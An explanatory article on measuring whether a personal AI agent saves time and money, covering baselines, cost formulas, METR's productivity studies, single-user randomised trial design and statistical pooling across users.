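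Suppose a user missed 8% of deadlines before adopting an agent, would now miss 12% without it, and the agent misses 9%. Adopting the agent made things slightly worse, because the right baseline for that decision is the original 8%. For deciding whether to switch it off tomorrow, the right baseline is 12%, at least until the user gets back into practice. A user who first measures their own performance after a year with the agent will have only the 12% figure, so adopting the agent will look like an improvement when it wasn't.

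The user can check for this by doing one type of task without the agent for a month each year. The first week or two will probably be the worst, so it makes sense to record each week separately.

### Tasks the user would never have done

Some of an agent's work has no human baseline because the user would never have done it. In *I Hired an AI to Do My Chores* (2026), Jack Cheng, an editor at the publication Every, describes hoping that OpenClaw could go through over 1,000 online accounts and change the leaked passwords, a task few people would do by hand.

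If changing a password takes three minutes, changing 1,000 takes 50 hours, but as with Bhatia's wedding invitation, that isn't time saved. A user who knew about the job and chose not to do it presumably thought it was worth less than 50 hours of their time, and its true value may be a small fraction of that. The user can instead ask what they would have paid for the result, or use the money gained where there is any. The television refund is worth $300 if it arrives, however long the paperwork would have taken. If the user never knew that the price had dropped, they didn't choose to skip the refund, so the time needed to claim it isn't an upper limit on its value.

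The agent's errors still count on tasks the user would not otherwise have done. If the agent locks the user out of their bank account while handling passwords that nobody would otherwise have touched, all of the harm is additional. On tasks the user would have done anyway, their own mistakes would have caused some harm without the agent.

The simplest way to identify these tasks is for the user to record, when making each request, whether they would otherwise have done the task themselves. A month later, they can easily believe, mistakenly, that they would have got round to it. For standing requests such as "watch for savings", the user can answer once for the whole category.

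### METR's estimate from transcripts

Measuring time saved from transcripts seems to take little extra work, because the agent produces them anyway. In February 2026, METR published a trial of this method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. The estimated time without AI was between about 1.5 and 13 times the estimated time with it, depending on the person.

To estimate time with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was running several sessions. To estimate time without AI, METR had GPT-5 read condensed transcripts and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. GPT-5 was supposed to count no time for failed work or for setting up the agent.

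The time without AI is a model's estimate, because nobody did the same work again by hand. METR could check the model's estimates only against 34 estimates made by people. The model's figures were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. The model tended to count a task as successful if the person left without complaining. It also judged each session separately, so it could give credit for work that a later session undid. Several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, and all of their figures were lower than those based on the transcripts.

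Tasks that the user would not have done without AI inflate the savings factor further. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise. METR also checked eight sets of code changes by one of its own staff members, who would not have made 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. For reasons like these, METR treats the savings factor as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity.

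The ten-minute windows would also need changing for household use. Twelve five-second approvals spread over a day would count as two hours, but half an hour spent checking the agent's payments on the bank's website would count as nothing, because the user typed no message. A user could get better figures by timing themselves on 20 or 30 ordinary errands before adopting the agent. If they also want a model's estimates, they could compare them with these times to see how far off the model tends to be.

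### Calculating the net benefit

The monthly net benefit, in money, is

w × (T₀ − T₁) + V − F − (H₁ − H₀)

T₀ is the time the user would spend doing the tasks alone, including fixing their own mistakes. T₁ is the time they spend on instructions, checking, repairs and upkeep when they use the agent. An hour is worth w, the newly possible tasks are worth V, and running the agent costs F. The expected harm is H₁ with the agent and H₀ without it.

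In a hypothetical month, the agent handles 300 tasks. Without the agent, the user would have done 200 of them, at three minutes each, and would never have done the other 100. The agent makes nine errors, and each takes 20 minutes to fix.

| | User alone | User supervising agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the tasks or giving instructions | 10 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| Checking | – | 2 h | – |
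| Repairs | 1 h | 3 h | 3 h |
| Upkeep | – | 1 h | 1 h |
| Cost of that time at $20 an hour | $220 | $140 | $100 |
| Running cost | – | $20 | $20 |
| Expected harm | $35 | $25 | $250 |
| Value of newly possible tasks | – | −$30 | −$30 |
| **Total cost** | **$255** | **$155** | **$340** |

Supervising the agent is worth $100 a month compared with working alone. Leaving it unsupervised saves another two hours but costs $85 more than working alone, because the user no longer catches errors before they do damage. Counting the 100 new tasks as five hours saved ($100) instead of at their actual value ($30) would have raised the supervised agent's calculated benefit to $170.

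The checking line should include work the user does before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. For someone booking a hotel, the equivalents might be setting a spending limit, agreeing on a shortlist, watching the booking and reading the confirmation. A user who times only the reading of the confirmation will underestimate how long supervision takes.

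Upkeep, such as renewing logins, installing updates, correcting the agent's saved notes and finding out why it stopped working overnight, is easy to leave out because it doesn't belong to any errand. Cheng set up OpenClaw to take over chores such as keeping an iCloud account under its storage limit, and ended up maintaining the agent instead. In the invented month, five more hours of upkeep would cancel the whole benefit. The user should also spread the set-up time over the months they keep the agent. Six hours of set-up adds half an hour a month if they keep it for a year, but three hours a month if they give up after two months.

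Running costs vary widely. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, a self-described demanding user reports that OpenClaw would cost $25 to $50 a day for work that included coding and summarising large archives. If the user's time is valued at $20 an hour, the agent would have to save 75 to 150 minutes a day to cover that cost alone.

Expected harm is the least certain figure in the table. Suppose the agent could lose up to $200 in a single wrong payment and hasn't made one in 40 days. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three every 40 days, which would lose $450 a month, far more than the $100 benefit. After a full year without one, the limit falls to three a year, or $50 a month, and the supervised agent would still come out ahead. The user's own rate is easier to estimate because their bank statements go back for years.

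## Randomly assigning tasks to the agent or the user

A user who compares the months before and after they started using the agent may mistake a quiet month for an improvement. An n-of-1 trial deals with this by switching several times, in random order, between the user doing the tasks and the agent doing them, so a busy week is as likely to be assigned to the user as to the agent.

### How doctors run a trial on one patient

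Hogben and Sim described such trials to physicians in 1953, but no one promoted the idea effectively until Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University took it up in the 1980s. His work included a 1986 paper on randomised trials in individual patients. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published trials, according to *N-of-1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025).

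In a painkiller trial, the patient might take the drug for one week and a placebo for another, in an order decided by a coin flip, and repeat the pair several times. They repeat it because one good week could be luck. The order is random because a patient who was recovering anyway would otherwise credit whichever pill came last. Masking, which means not telling the patient which pill they are taking, also helps by keeping their hopes for the drug from affecting their pain scores.

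The drug may also linger in the body and affect the placebo week, an effect called carryover. Doctors can add a washout, a gap without treatment between periods, or ignore the first readings of each period. In the blood-sugar experiment that Daza describes, the participant followed each night of four hours' sleep or less with two nights of at least six.

De Carvalho and colleagues condense the current guidance into ten steps. Researchers should first ask whether a trial is appropriate, which is mainly the case when nobody knows which treatment is better for this patient. They should then fix the outcome, the number of periods and the analysis before starting. A household can skip the ethics committee and the public registry, but a dated one-page plan is still worth writing, because a user who picks the outcome afterwards can nearly always find one on which the agent did well.

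### Where a personal agent fits the design

Personal agents suit this kind of trial because their tasks recur and most outcomes are known quickly. There is always another batch of email or another bill to compare. The user can often check by evening whether the morning summary left anything out, although a refund may take weeks.

The lack of a placebo is harder to overcome. The user always knows whether the agent is on, and in weeks without it they may try harder to beat it or put tasks off until it is back. A masked grader can mark both sides' work fairly but can't correct for differences in effort. It helps to choose outcomes that don't depend on anyone's mood, such as late fees or unanswered messages.

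An agent's memory also persists, so a preference it saved in week one will still be there in week eleven, and no washout period will remove it. The user could restore the same copy of the agent's notes at the start of each week assigned to the agent. This would make the weeks comparable, but the trial would then measure an agent that never gains experience. For someone deciding whether to keep an agent, it is probably better to let the memory grow, even though the result is then an average over a changing system.

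Some carryover comes from lasting changes the agent makes. If it sets up a direct debit during one of its weeks, the debit also pays the bill in the user's weeks. Those payments are counted as the user's successes, which makes the agent look less useful than it is. The plan should forbid new standing arrangements during the trial, or separately count the bills they cover.

A household can't have a true washout period, because bills fall due even when no one is in charge. The user can instead exclude the first day or two of each week from the analysis, but excluding two days discards 29% of the data.

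The user also changes over time, learning how to word requests and which jobs to check, and can't unlearn this when the agent is off. Daza notes that studies in education often switch conditions only once because people can't forget a skill on demand. A household can reduce the problem by practising with the agent for a month before random assignment begins.

### A coin for each task or each week

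The user can flip a coin for each task to decide whether they or the agent will do it. With 400 tasks, this gives 400 separate random assignments, and a hectic week affects the agent's tasks and the user's about equally. But the user has to notice a task before they can flip a coin for it, so this design can't count silent omissions. It works much better for errands that start with a request, like shortlisting hotels, than for watching an inbox.

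For email, a mail rule could assign tasks by sending a random half of all conversations to a folder that only the agent handles. The rule should keep all messages in a conversation together, or the agent may answer a message without having seen the one before it. At the end of the month, the user searches both halves for messages that needed a reply and didn't get one.

Tasks can still interfere with each other. If the agent books the dentist for Tuesday at four and the user promises to collect a friend at the same time, it is unclear who made the error. Assigning individual tasks by coin flip also leaves out the work of maintaining the agent, such as renewing its logins.

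Switching by the week captures both the upkeep and the omissions, but it allows far fewer random assignments. Switching by the day is a middle option, but many household tasks last longer than a day. Either schedule needs a rule for tasks that are unfinished when a switch happens. The simplest is that whoever was in charge when the task arrived keeps it until it is done. During the user's weeks, the agent may finish its old tasks but not take new ones.

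### Effects that last for several days

The best schedule depends on how long the agent's effects last and which of them the user wants to measure. Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, work this out for a simple model of lagged effects:

Yₜ = α + β₁Zₜ + β₂Zₜ₋₁ + … + β_K Zₜ₋K₊₁ + εₜ

For a household, Yₜ could be the minutes the user spends on errands on day t. Zₜ is 1 if the agent is on that day and 0 if it is off. Without the agent, the user typically spends α minutes a day on errands, and εₜ is random variation. The coefficient β₁ is the agent's effect on the same day, β₂ its effect on the next day, and so on for K days.

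Suppose errands take the user 60 minutes a day alone. The agent saves 30 minutes on the day but leaves small messes that cost five minutes on each of the next two days. Then β₁ = −30, β₂ = 5 and β₃ = 5, and someone who used the agent every day would save

30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes a day

If the user flips a coin every morning, agent days will take 35 minutes on average and the user's own days 65. The 30-minute difference overstates the long-run saving by half, because the clearing-up takes equal time on both kinds of day and cancels out. To find the long-run saving, the user has to estimate all three coefficients by regression and add them.

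Strict daily alternation would be worse than random assignment. Every day without the agent would follow a day with it, so the user couldn't tell whether those days were slow because the agent wasn't used or because of what it did the day before.

Guo and Liang first consider schedules that switch at random with a constant probability each day. For measuring the effect at any single lag, the best probability is one half, which is the same as flipping a fair coin every day. This is also the safest choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which combination of effects they will want to measure. For measuring the total effect over several days, the best probability shrinks towards zero, because long unbroken stretches give the effects time to add up.

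A schedule that never switches is useless, so for totals they turn to fixed blocks of l days. Blocks shorter than K can't separate all the effects. For a total that covers some but not all of the K days, longer blocks give a variance proportional to

l + l/(l − K + 1)

which is lowest when l is about K − 1 + √(K − 1). If the model allows for five days of effects, that is 4 + √4 = 6 days. Their formulas give these relative variances for K = 5, where a schedule with twice the variance needs about twice as many days:

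| Schedule | Same-day effect | Total over four days |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin every day | 4 | 16 |
| Blocks of six days | 9 | 9 |
| Blocks of seven days | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Week-long blocks are convenient for a household and almost as good as the ideal six-day blocks. To estimate the total effect, someone who flips a coin daily would need about 1.8 times as many days as someone who switches in six-day blocks.

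Fixed blocks can be much less accurate than coin flips when the outcome drifts over time and the analysis ignores the drift. In a household, errands piling up before Christmas could cause such a drift. In one simulation with an upward drift, the true total effect was 3, and the estimate was too low by an average of 1.26 with fixed blocks and 0.08 with coin flips. Fixed blocks did better when the effects lasted a day longer than the model allowed. The true total effect was then 4, and the estimate was too low by 0.04 with fixed blocks and 1.03 with coin flips.

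A reasonable compromise is to group the weeks into pairs and flip a coin to decide whether the agent or the user handles the tasks first in each pair. This is close to what doctors already do. A week is long enough for most effects to add up, and the random order keeps either the agent or the user from always going last. The model assumes that the schedule doesn't depend on past results, so a user who switches the agent off early after a bad day breaks that assumption.

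### Testing six pairs of weeks

Here is an invented trial with six pairs of weeks, in which the outcome is the hours the user spends on errands, including time spent supervising the agent:

| Pair | Week with the agent | Week without it | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

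The agent saved 7.5 hours in all, or 1.25 hours a week. A randomisation test measures how likely a saving this large would be from the coin flips alone. If the agent made no difference, each week would have taken the same time whichever way the coin fell, and only the labels would have changed. Swapping the labels in a pair turns a saving into a loss of the same size. Six pairs give 2⁶ = 64 equally likely sets of labels.

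The user then finds three sets with a total saving of at least 7.5 hours: the actual one, one in which all six pairs favour the agent, and one in which only the half-hour difference goes against the agent. The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/64, or 4.7%. Also counting total losses of at least 7.5 hours doubles the p-value to 9.4%.

With six pairs of weeks, the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/64 (1.6%), even if the agent wins every pair by a large margin. With four pairs, the minimum is 1/16 (6.25%), so the trial cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. More tasks per week would make each week's figure steadier, but the minimum depends only on the number of pairs. If the user instead picked any six of the 12 weeks at random, there would be 924 possible schedules and the minimum would fall to 1/924, but the agent might get most of its weeks in December.

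The test's main advantage over an ordinary t-test is that it doesn't assume that weeks or tasks are independent. De Carvalho and colleagues cite a review that found that 84% of published medical n-of-1 trials ignored the correlation between successive measurements.

The same reasoning gives a range for the saving. The user subtracts a supposed saving, say two hours, from every difference and repeats the test. If all six remainders have the same sign, the user can reject that saving at the 3% level (2/64, counting both directions). Six pairs give a 97% interval that runs from the smallest difference to the largest, here from one hour lost to 2.5 hours gained. This interval assumes that the agent saves the same amount every week. After twelve weeks of careful records, a saving is likely, but its size is still very uncertain.

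### How many tasks a trial needs

Errors need more data than hours, because most tasks go well and reveal little. Suppose the user gets 10% of tasks wrong (p₁) and the agent gets 5% wrong (p₂), with an average of p̄ = 7.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each side needs

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 435 tasks

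That makes 870 tasks in total, or about 12 weeks at ten tasks a day. Telling a 4% rate from a 2% rate takes about 1,140 tasks in each group, or about seven and a half months at the same pace. Larger differences take fewer tasks to detect, so telling 10% from 2% takes only about 140 in each group.

These figures assume that tasks fail independently. If errors cluster by day, with the within-day correlation of 0.1 from the earlier example, a trial that switches by the day or week needs 1.9 times as many tasks, so a 12-week trial would take nearly 24 weeks. Flipping a coin for each task increases the number needed by less, because a bad day for the user affects both the agent's tasks and the user's. But an expired login would still spoil all the agent's tasks that day.

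A trial of time savings needs fewer tasks if, before flipping the coin, the user writes down how long each task should take. The analysis can then remove variation that comes from some tasks being longer than others. If the correlation between forecast and actual times is 0.6, the forecasts remove 0.6² = 36% of the variance, and the trial needs about a third fewer tasks.

### A programmer's coin flips

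No n-of-1 trial of a general personal agent has been published, so the nearest examples come from programming. *Where's the Shovelware?* (Judge, 2025) describes a trial in which Judge was the only subject. Judge had thought that AI tools reduced the time tasks took by about 25%, but began to doubt this after reading about a larger experiment.

Kling, in *AI and Software Productivity*, quotes Judge's method, which anyone could copy. For each task, Judge estimated how long it would take by hand, then flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded the start and end times. After six weeks, the tasks with AI had taken a median of 21% longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judge thought it would take another four months of data to tell whether AI helped or hindered.

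Extending Judge's six weeks by four months would give about four times as much data and roughly halve the standard error. Few people would keep flipping coins to assign tasks for that long, and the tools would have changed by the end.

Judge argues that if AI had doubled the speed of the work, even six weeks would have shown it clearly. A short trial by one person can therefore rule out a dramatic benefit, though not a modest one. The close match between Judge's 21% and the 19% in the larger experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a figure this noisy could easily have been far from 19%. Judge also knew the larger experiment's result before starting and could not avoid knowing which tasks used AI, so expectation may have slowed some of those tasks.

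### METR's early-2025 trial

METR ran the larger experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average.

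Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

This gap between perceived and measured speed is the best argument for timing tasks instead of relying on impressions. The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how the tool affected their speed. Screen recordings suggest one reason. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. Someone who supervises a household agent may likewise remember the typing they avoided and forget the time they spent checking.

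The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of AI, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also worked on large projects they knew unusually well. But the trial has useful lessons for anyone running their own. The raw difference between the two groups of tasks was 34% rather than 19%, partly because slightly harder tasks happened to land in the AI group. Becker and colleagues could correct for this only because they had collected forecasts before assigning the tasks.

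They also compared tasks by whether the coin flip had allowed AI, not by whether the programmer used it. In the recordings they checked, programmers didn't use AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. A household should also compare tasks by their original assignment. If the user takes over a half-finished booking from the agent, the booking should still count as the agent's task. Otherwise, the agent's results will include only the tasks that were easy for it.

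### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning programmers (interval from −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the newcomers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more programmers were choosing not to take part.

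Some programmers stayed out of METR's trial because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the trial was missing the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One held back any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Leaving some tasks out of the random assignment can distort the measured time saving. Suppose that in one month a user has 60 quick errands that take ten minutes each by hand and 40 tedious ones that take half an hour each. The agent saves 10% of the time on the quick errands and 70% on the tedious ones. Doing everything by hand would take 30 hours and using the agent for everything would take 15, a saving of 50%. But if the user randomly assigns only the quick errands, the trial will measure a saving of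 10%.

The absence of some enthusiasts and some tasks from the trial tends to make AI look less useful than it is, and METR treats its estimates as likely lower bounds on the benefit. A reanalysis of the data by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports this. It found a 12% speed-up on tasks where programmers had expected a large benefit, compared with 6% overall. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour in the second trial, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

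One participant in the first METR trial recalls, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. A household user may instead hold back important tasks, such as a tax return, for fear that the coin flip will assign them to the agent. The trial then leaves out the tasks where the agent could do the most damage, and the agent looks safer than it is. The direction of the bias depends on which assignment the user dreads, so the user should log a reason for every task they keep out.

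People can also skip or postpone tasks after they are assigned. One programmer in METR's second trial completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. In a personal trial, a user might put off an insurance renewal until the agent's next week. The trial should count each task in the week it arrived and treat an unfinished task as a failure for whoever was assigned it. Otherwise, the user's results will include only the tasks they felt like doing.

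Timing tasks has also become harder, because people do other things while an agent works. The user should record the minutes they spend on the task themselves separately from the time they wait for the result.

### METR's remedies, tried on one user

METR lists several ways to fix its study design. Short, intensive trials would help a household most, since almost anyone can put up with assigning tasks by coin flip for two weeks. But at ten tasks a day, two weeks gives only 70 tasks each for the agent and the user, which is enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from one of about 29%, but not from one of 15%. METR would also consider paying people more to comply, but that wouldn't help a household, which has nobody to pay.

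A fixed list of tasks keeps the user from withholding tasks, because the user commits to the list before the first coin flip. Someone could write 20 pairs of similar errands, such as finding a plumber and finding an electrician, and flip a coin to decide which errand in each pair goes to the agent. The errands would be somewhat artificial, and the user would know they were coming, so this method works better for measuring time than for finding omissions.

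METR also suggests randomising whole people, with each person using AI for everything or nothing. A single user can do something similar by randomising whole weeks. They then can't exempt a single errand, although they can still move errands between weeks unless they log the date each one arrived. METR warns that its version would put off even more of the people who dislike working without AI, and a single user may likewise be unwilling to go a week without their agent.

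The other proposals don't use random assignment. Existing records and questionnaires are easier to collect, but a change in the records could come from the agent or from a quiet month, and questionnaire answers are again subject to the perception gap. Averaging over thousands of respondents might cancel out some of their errors, but here there is only one respondent. Tests of agents working alone don't measure the user's supervision or how the user performs without the agent.

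Weighting the random assignment toward the agent might be a better remedy for one person, although METR doesn't propose it. Suppose each task has an 80% chance of going to the agent. Uneven groups make the comparison less precise, so the trial needs about 56% more tasks, or roughly 1,360 instead of 870. But the user does only about 270 of them by hand, compared with 435 under an even split. Since each task is less likely to go to the user, people may hold back fewer tasks, though nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

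### Is it worth the trouble?

Doctors have tested whether n-of-1 trials help the people who take part in them, with disappointing results. In the PREEMPT study, reported in *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*, Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested whether such trials improved the treatment of long-term pain, noting that the trials could be burdensome. They assigned 108 patients to run their own trials and 107 to usual care.

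Each patient in the trial group chose two treatments with their clinician. *The PREEMPT study* describes a phone app called Trialist that reminded patients what to take and collected daily reports of pain and side effects. After six months, pain interfered with their lives no less than it did for patients in usual care. Kravitz told Healio (2018) that the app had made taking part easy and that the team had expected a different result. In an accompanying commentary, Mirza and Guyatt called n-of-1 trials a "beautiful idea being vanquished by cruel and ugly evidence", although Guyatt had earlier championed the method.

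Several researchers wrote to the journal to disagree. Smith, a San Francisco doctor with an inflamed gullet, had avoided a series of endoscopies by testing the effect of dairy. The symptoms went away during eight weeks without it and came back after a meal of bread pudding with ice cream. The trial had no masking or randomisation, but it hardly needed them because the effect was so large and quick. Similarly, a user whose agent cuts errands from five hours a week to one doesn't need a randomisation test.

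In a letter published with Smith's, McDonald and colleagues pointed out that more than 75% of the PREEMPT patients found neither of their treatments better. These patients had no better treatment to switch to, so their trials could hardly have reduced their pain. Some of the trials lasted only four weeks, with one or two weeks on each treatment, and might have missed a real difference. In another letter, Chapple and Blackston noted that the main result leaned towards the n-of-1 group (p = 0.09) and that the study recruited fewer people than planned. Kravitz and two colleagues replied that the 12% shortfall might not have changed the outcome. They also pointed to other benefits, including more shared decisions about medicines and a better chance of a large improvement.

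These replies are fair but don't remove the objection. A trial is useful only if it finds a difference and the person then acts on it. Kravitz and colleagues didn't track whether patients kept to the treatment that worked better for them. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* reports that preferences changed among 87 patients who finished and saw their results, but not always in the expected direction. Likewise, a user who likes their agent may keep it whatever the trial finds.

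The value of a trial can be estimated roughly in advance. Five minutes of logging a day for 12 weeks comes to seven hours, or $140 at $20 an hour. Suppose the result has a one-in-four chance of changing the user's mind, and the better choice would then be worth $50 a month for a year. The expected gain is 0.25 × $600 = $150, only $10 more than the logging costs. If the better choice is worth $200 a month, the expected gain is $600 and the trial is clearly worthwhile. There is no gain if the user would keep the agent whatever the result.

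This calculation is less favorable for agents than for painkillers because the result goes out of date. The METR participant who held back daunting tasks also warned that people still citing the trial three months later would be making a mistake. An agent that gets a new model every month would change about three times during a 12-week trial, so it is optimistic to assume a year of benefit. For most households, flipping a coin for two weeks to assign only the most costly type of errand, and perhaps repeating this after a big update, is likely to be a better use of time than one long trial of everything.

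## Combining many single-user studies

After recording six pairs of weeks, the invented household knew that its agent probably saved time, but only roughly how much. If a hundred households ran the same trial, they could measure the average saving far more precisely. Their combined records would also show how much the saving differs between users, improve the estimate for each household, and cover enough tasks to reveal harms that few users would see on their own. Since there are no published trials of personal agents to pool, the methods below come mostly from medicine and the household figures are invented.

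### How much to borrow from other users

*Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials* (Yang, Steingrimsson and Schmid, 2021) distinguishes no pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling. With no pooling, each user's result is estimated from that user's data alone. Complete pooling assumes that the agent works equally well for everyone and combines all the data. Partial pooling assumes that users differ but have something in common, so it estimates each user's result from that user's data and everyone else's, with the data determining how much everyone else's count.

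Complete pooling is misleading when a few heavy users supply most of the tasks. Suppose nine users log 100 tasks each with 3% errors, and a tenth user logs 2,000 tasks with 10% errors. Together they have 227 errors in 2,900 tasks, or 7.8%, but the average of the ten users' error rates is only 3.7%. Estimating each user's error rate separately (no pooling) avoids this problem but gives light users very little information. An agent that has made no errors in 20 tasks gets an implausible estimate of 0%.

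### A model for error counts

Partial pooling needs a hierarchical model, which has one level for tasks and another for users. Suppose user i has logged nᵢ tasks with yᵢ errors, and θᵢ is the agent's long-run error rate for that user. A standard model is

yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

θᵢ ~ Beta(μM, (1 − μ)M)

The binomial line treats each task as an independent chance of error with probability θᵢ. The beta line lets the long-run rates vary around a population average μ, and a larger M means that they vary less. Together they give this estimate for user i:

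(yᵢ + μM) / (nᵢ + M)

The user would get the same answer by adding M imaginary tasks to the log, with errors at the population rate.

Take a user with 4 errors in 40 tasks, or 10%. If the population average is 5% and carries the weight of 60 tasks, the user adds 60 tasks with 3 errors:

(4 + 3) / (40 + 60) = 7%

The 95% interval runs from about 3% to 13%, compared with 3% to 24% from the user's log alone. The estimate for the agent with no errors in 20 tasks would be 3.75% instead of zero.

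Medical researchers already use models like this for yes-or-no outcomes. *Aggregated n-of-1 trials of central nervous system stimulants versus placebo*, a pilot study in children with brain injuries, describes how each new patient's trial updates the estimate for the whole group.

### What sets the weight

The weight of 60 tasks follows from how much users' true error rates differ. If σ is the standard deviation of those rates, then

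M = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

When users hardly differ, other people's records are good evidence about this user, so M is large. With a population average of 5%, the user with 4 errors in 40 tasks would get these estimates:

| Spread between users (σ) | Weight of the average (M) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 474 tasks | 5.4% |
| 2.8 points | 60 tasks | 7.0% |
| 5 points | 18 tasks | 8.4% |

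To estimate σ, the analyst has to remove the variation due to chance from the recorded error rates. Suppose 50 users log 100 tasks each, and their error rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Even if every agent were equally good, chance would produce a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95/100) = 2.2 points. Subtracting the variances gives σ = √(3.5² − 2.2²) = 2.7 points, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 60 tasks.

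With eight users instead of 50, the same figures would fit a real spread anywhere from under one point to nearly seven, and a weight anywhere from about ten tasks to several hundred. The answer then depends heavily on the prior, which is the analyst's assumption about the spread before seeing the data. Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, advise trying different priors in such cases to see how much the results change. *N-of-1 Design and Its Applications to Personalized Treatment Studies* warns that Bayesian analyses with different priors can reach different conclusions.

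The user's own tasks may also deserve less weight if errors cluster by day. With clustering as strong as in the earlier example, 40 tasks provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the estimate falls from 7% to 6.3%.

### When shrinkage misleads

Statisticians call this pull towards the average "shrinkage". It makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it can make them less accurate for an unusual user. Suppose the agent can't operate the website of one user's bank, so its true error rate for that user is 20%. A typical log of 40 tasks would contain 8 errors, and the model would shrink the estimated error rate to (8 + 3)/(40 + 60) = 11%. The user would expect about half as many errors as the agent will actually make.

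The pull toward the average weakens as the log grows, so 80 errors in 400 tasks, a raw rate of 20%, would give an estimate of 18%. But it is better to compare the user with similar users from the start. Once the analyst knows about the bank, that means other customers of the same bank, whose average error rate might be close to 20%. The user's language, email provider, permissions and mix of tasks could matter just as much, so the pooled data has to include them.

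The model can also misrepresent how error rates vary across users. If the agent's error rate is 3% for most users and 23% for a few, a model that fits a single smooth distribution will give some users estimates of around 10%, although no user has a true rate near that. A plot of everyone's unshrunken rates would often reveal this. For a risky decision, such as letting the agent pay bills alone, the upper end of the interval matters as well as the estimate.

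### Zucker's method for combining trials

To learn whether the agent does better than the user, researchers have to pool the difference between the two across studies. In *Combining single patient (N-of-1) trials to estimate population treatment effects*, Zucker, Schmid and colleagues (1997) presented a hierarchical model for this kind of pooling. They applied it to 23 published trials, each comparing amitriptyline with a placebo in one patient with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes long-term pain. The model estimates the drug's effect in the population, then uses that estimate to adjust each patient's result by an amount that depends on how much results vary within and between patients.

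*From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects* describes the adjusted figure as a form of weighted average. In the simplest case,

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × group average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between users and s is the standard error of this user's own result. The invented household saved 1.25 hours a week, with a standard error of 0.53 hours. If the average household saved half an hour and τ were also half an hour, w would be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.28) = 0.47, and the household's estimate would fall to about 0.85 hours.

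A treatment can help on average even when only some people benefit. Schmid and Yang analysed trials of special diets in children with inflammatory bowel disease. Certain diets reduced pain on average, but only a subset of the children benefited, and withdrawing from the study was a good sign that a child had not. If researchers pooled agent trials and left out everyone who disconnected the agent halfway, they would probably lose data from the users it served worst.

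### More users or more tasks each

Suppose researchers can afford to grade 4,000 tasks. With an average error rate of 5% and a spread of 2.8 points between users, the standard errors in percentage points would be roughly:

| Design | Population average | One user, own log only | One user, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 users, 400 tasks each | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 40 users, 100 tasks each | 0.56 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
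| 100 users, 40 tasks each | 0.44 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Including more users improves the estimate of average reliability, because extra tasks from the same ten people don't measure how other people differ from them. Longer logs improve the estimate for each individual, and pooling data across users helps most when the logs are short.

Yang, Steingrimsson and Schmid found the same trade-off for trials. Taking more measurements from each person raises the total number a study needs if the treatment's effect differs between people, but barely changes it if the effect is the same for everyone. They recommend first finding the designs that are large enough to detect the average effect, then choosing one that also estimates individual effects precisely enough. In one of their examples, 32 people each go through four treatment periods, with six measurements per period.

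Their formulas assume no trend or carryover, which is optimistic for an agent that learns. De Carvalho and colleagues cite a comparison in which several methods for analysing a series of n-of-1 trials all performed well, but only when there was no carryover and the treatment in one period didn't depend on earlier ones.

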